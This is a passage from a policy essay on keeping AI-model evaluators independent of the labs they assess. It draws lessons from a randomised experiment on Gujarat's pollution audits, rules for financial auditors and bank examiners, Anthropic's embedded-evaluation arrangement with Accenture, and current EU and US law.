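- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
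- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants audited under the old rules, where the auditors didn't expect a check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne dust. When the colleges repeated the readings, they found that 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

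The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. But it wasn't complete, because even under the new rules 39% of dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small breaches.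 The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised the bonus. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could get round higher pay by bribing the auditor. Repeat readings do little if a lenient auditor can still win the next contract, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

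In 2012 the regulator formally approved random allocation of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put the changes into practice in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. J-PAL reports that under the statewide scheme, software assigns the auditors and the plants pay a fixed charge. The plants therefore still pay for the audits, but they can't choose a friendly auditor.

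### What AI labs could copy

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Labs could pay in according to how much computing power they use for training, and an independent body could set the fees. It would have to be independent of the labs as a group, because they all benefit from lenient evaluators. A government could run it instead, but a minister who wanted the country's AI industry to grow might then cut its budget after a harsh report. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

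Random assignment is harder because there are fewer evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, while perhaps a dozen organisations can evaluate frontier models, and several of those have ties to a lab. Choosing at random among the three or four qualified evaluators without ties would still stop a lab from picking the most lenient one. Each assignment should last several years, since an evaluator needs months to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

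Repeat checks could work better for AI than for factories in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from week to week, but a lab can store an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator can run the same test on it a year later. A verdict such as "catastrophic risk is low" is much harder to check because nobody has a true reading to compare it with. Paying for accuracy would then mean paying evaluators to agree with each other, and they might guess what the other team will say instead of reporting what they think. Bonuses should be limited to tests with definite answers and forecasts that can be checked within a year or two.

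The kind of bias also differs. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers and presumably knew it, so better incentives could stop them. An AI evaluator's bias is more likely to be sincere, as the forensic psychologists' was, and sincere bias may respond less to pay.

The biggest obstacle is that labs don't have to take part. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas OpenAI can turn away any evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the company's agreements with four assessors partly because nobody had forced it to sign them, but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September. Until a law requires labs to take part, a lab could publicly commit to accept whichever evaluator is chosen by lot, so that refusing would be embarrassing.

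### Auditors, bank examiners and officials

Other professions have had much longer to work out rules, and their rules differ most in who picks the person doing the judging.

| Arrangement | Who picks the judge? | Who pays? | Can the judged party end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | The company, through its board | The company | Yes, but it must announce the change |
| Bank examiner | The regulator | Often the banks, through compulsory fees | No |
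| Government official | The government | Taxpayers | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture investing too | No law prevents it |

**Financial auditors.** American rules forbid the people who audit a listed company to own any of its shares. If an auditor starts discussing a job with a client, the profession's code requires her to tell her firm and leave that audit until the talks end. A firm can't audit a company whose finance chief was on the firm's audit team for that company within the past year. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress also set up a body to inspect auditors and fine them, but it still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, and that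 Congress didn't adopt the idea. The rules therefore deal well with an individual auditor's shares and job talks, but they deal badly with a firm's wish to keep its client.

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who can demand any record and question staff under oath. For a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take a job at a bank she has overseen. Even so, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they worked in. Legal powers stop a bank from punishing an examiner, but she may still come to like the people she sees every day. Evaluators embedded in a lab have the same daily contact with staff and lack those legal powers.

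American criminal law forbids federal officials to take a substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, or an organisation with which they are negotiating a job. An official who decided a case about Anthropic while discussing a post there could go to prison. The law sensibly exempts small holdings of listed shares. It also sensibly lets an agency keep an expert with a conflict on an advisory committee, if a named official certifies in writing why the need for her services outweighs the conflict. Evaluators could adopt the same practice and explain why they kept someone on, so that readers could judge the explanation.

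### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It said it was paying Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer didn't exist yet.

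Accenture's business ties to Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the fee. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to bring its Claude models to large companies. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Stanciuc reported that Accenture was also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude dangerous, they would damage a product their colleagues recommend to clients. American auditing rules would let an auditor buy a client's software like any other customer, but a joint business to sell that software would almost certainly disqualify the auditor.

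Because of this other business, the arrangement fails the minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum published on the same day. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement in October that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators in the same announcement.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. If it had waited for a pooled fund, Accenture wouldn't be examining its models in the meantime. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, whereas a small evaluator might not survive the loss of its main client. Accenture also has a reputation with thousands of other customers to protect, though so did Arthur Andersen when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. And Anthropic was candid about the weakness of the arrangement. But admitting that someone else should pay doesn't make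 the evaluator independent, and a company with $1 billion to spend could have offered to put its share into a fund run by someone else, which other labs could then have joined. For now, readers should treat Accenture's favourable findings much as they would treat those of an auditor who also sells the client's products, and give close attention to any unfavourable ones.

### What the law requires

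The law demands much less of AI evaluators than of auditors or bank examiners.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, but lets them do the testing themselves. Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to use qualified independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and can't find anyone suitable. The company still appoints the evaluator. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint experts to help, who must be independent of every AI provider. This is the closest current law comes to a bank examiner for AI. The act is stricter still about the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people from their faces. These bodies must be independent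 of the provider and its competitors. Applying that rule to model evaluators would close the gap that Bak-Coleman found in their own standard.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new frontier model. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it doesn't define what makes an evaluator independent. A lab could hire a firm it partly owned and still comply, provided it described its use of outsiders truthfully. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect in January 2027. It also creates an AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers, where staff should already know how examiners work.

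Voluntary pledges partly make up for the limits of disclosure. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But that promise means little until someone other than the companies decides who counts as independent.

### Losing the people who understand

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who understand the systems. If the people who replaced them couldn't recognise a worthless test, they might approve a dangerous model, and their lack of ties would make the approval more convincing.

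Critics such as Gyges reply that evaluators can't reassure the public if the public has good reason to doubt them. This is also right, whether or not the evaluators are biased. Outsiders can rarely establish an evaluator's motives, so they can reasonably judge her by who chose her, who pays her and whether she is about to join the company.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the loss of competent judges comes from barring people with weak ties. Suppose 100 people could competently judge OpenAI's newest model. Of these, 30 work for OpenAI, own its shares or are discussing a job there, 10 have similar ties to a rival, 40 have only past jobs or casual friendships in the industry, and 20 have no ties. Barring everyone with a tie would leave 20 judges, while barring only the first two groups, whose ties are strong, would leave 60 and still allow the other 40 to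 advise. Someone whose closest friend runs the team under assessment should also count as strongly tied, even though no money is involved.

The results in Gujarat are another reason not to exclude too many people. The regulator got much more honest reports from the same audit firms by changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. If similar changes worked even partly in AI, labs and governments could keep most of the present experts and still give the public better reason to trust them.

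Experts without ties to the labs are scarce partly because there is too little independent money to pay them. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on the Accenture arrangement. In a pooled fund, that would pay for 400 evaluators at $500,000 each, more than ten times METR's staff. They would need time inside the labs to learn the work, and some would make friends there, but they wouldn't owe their jobs to the company they were judging.
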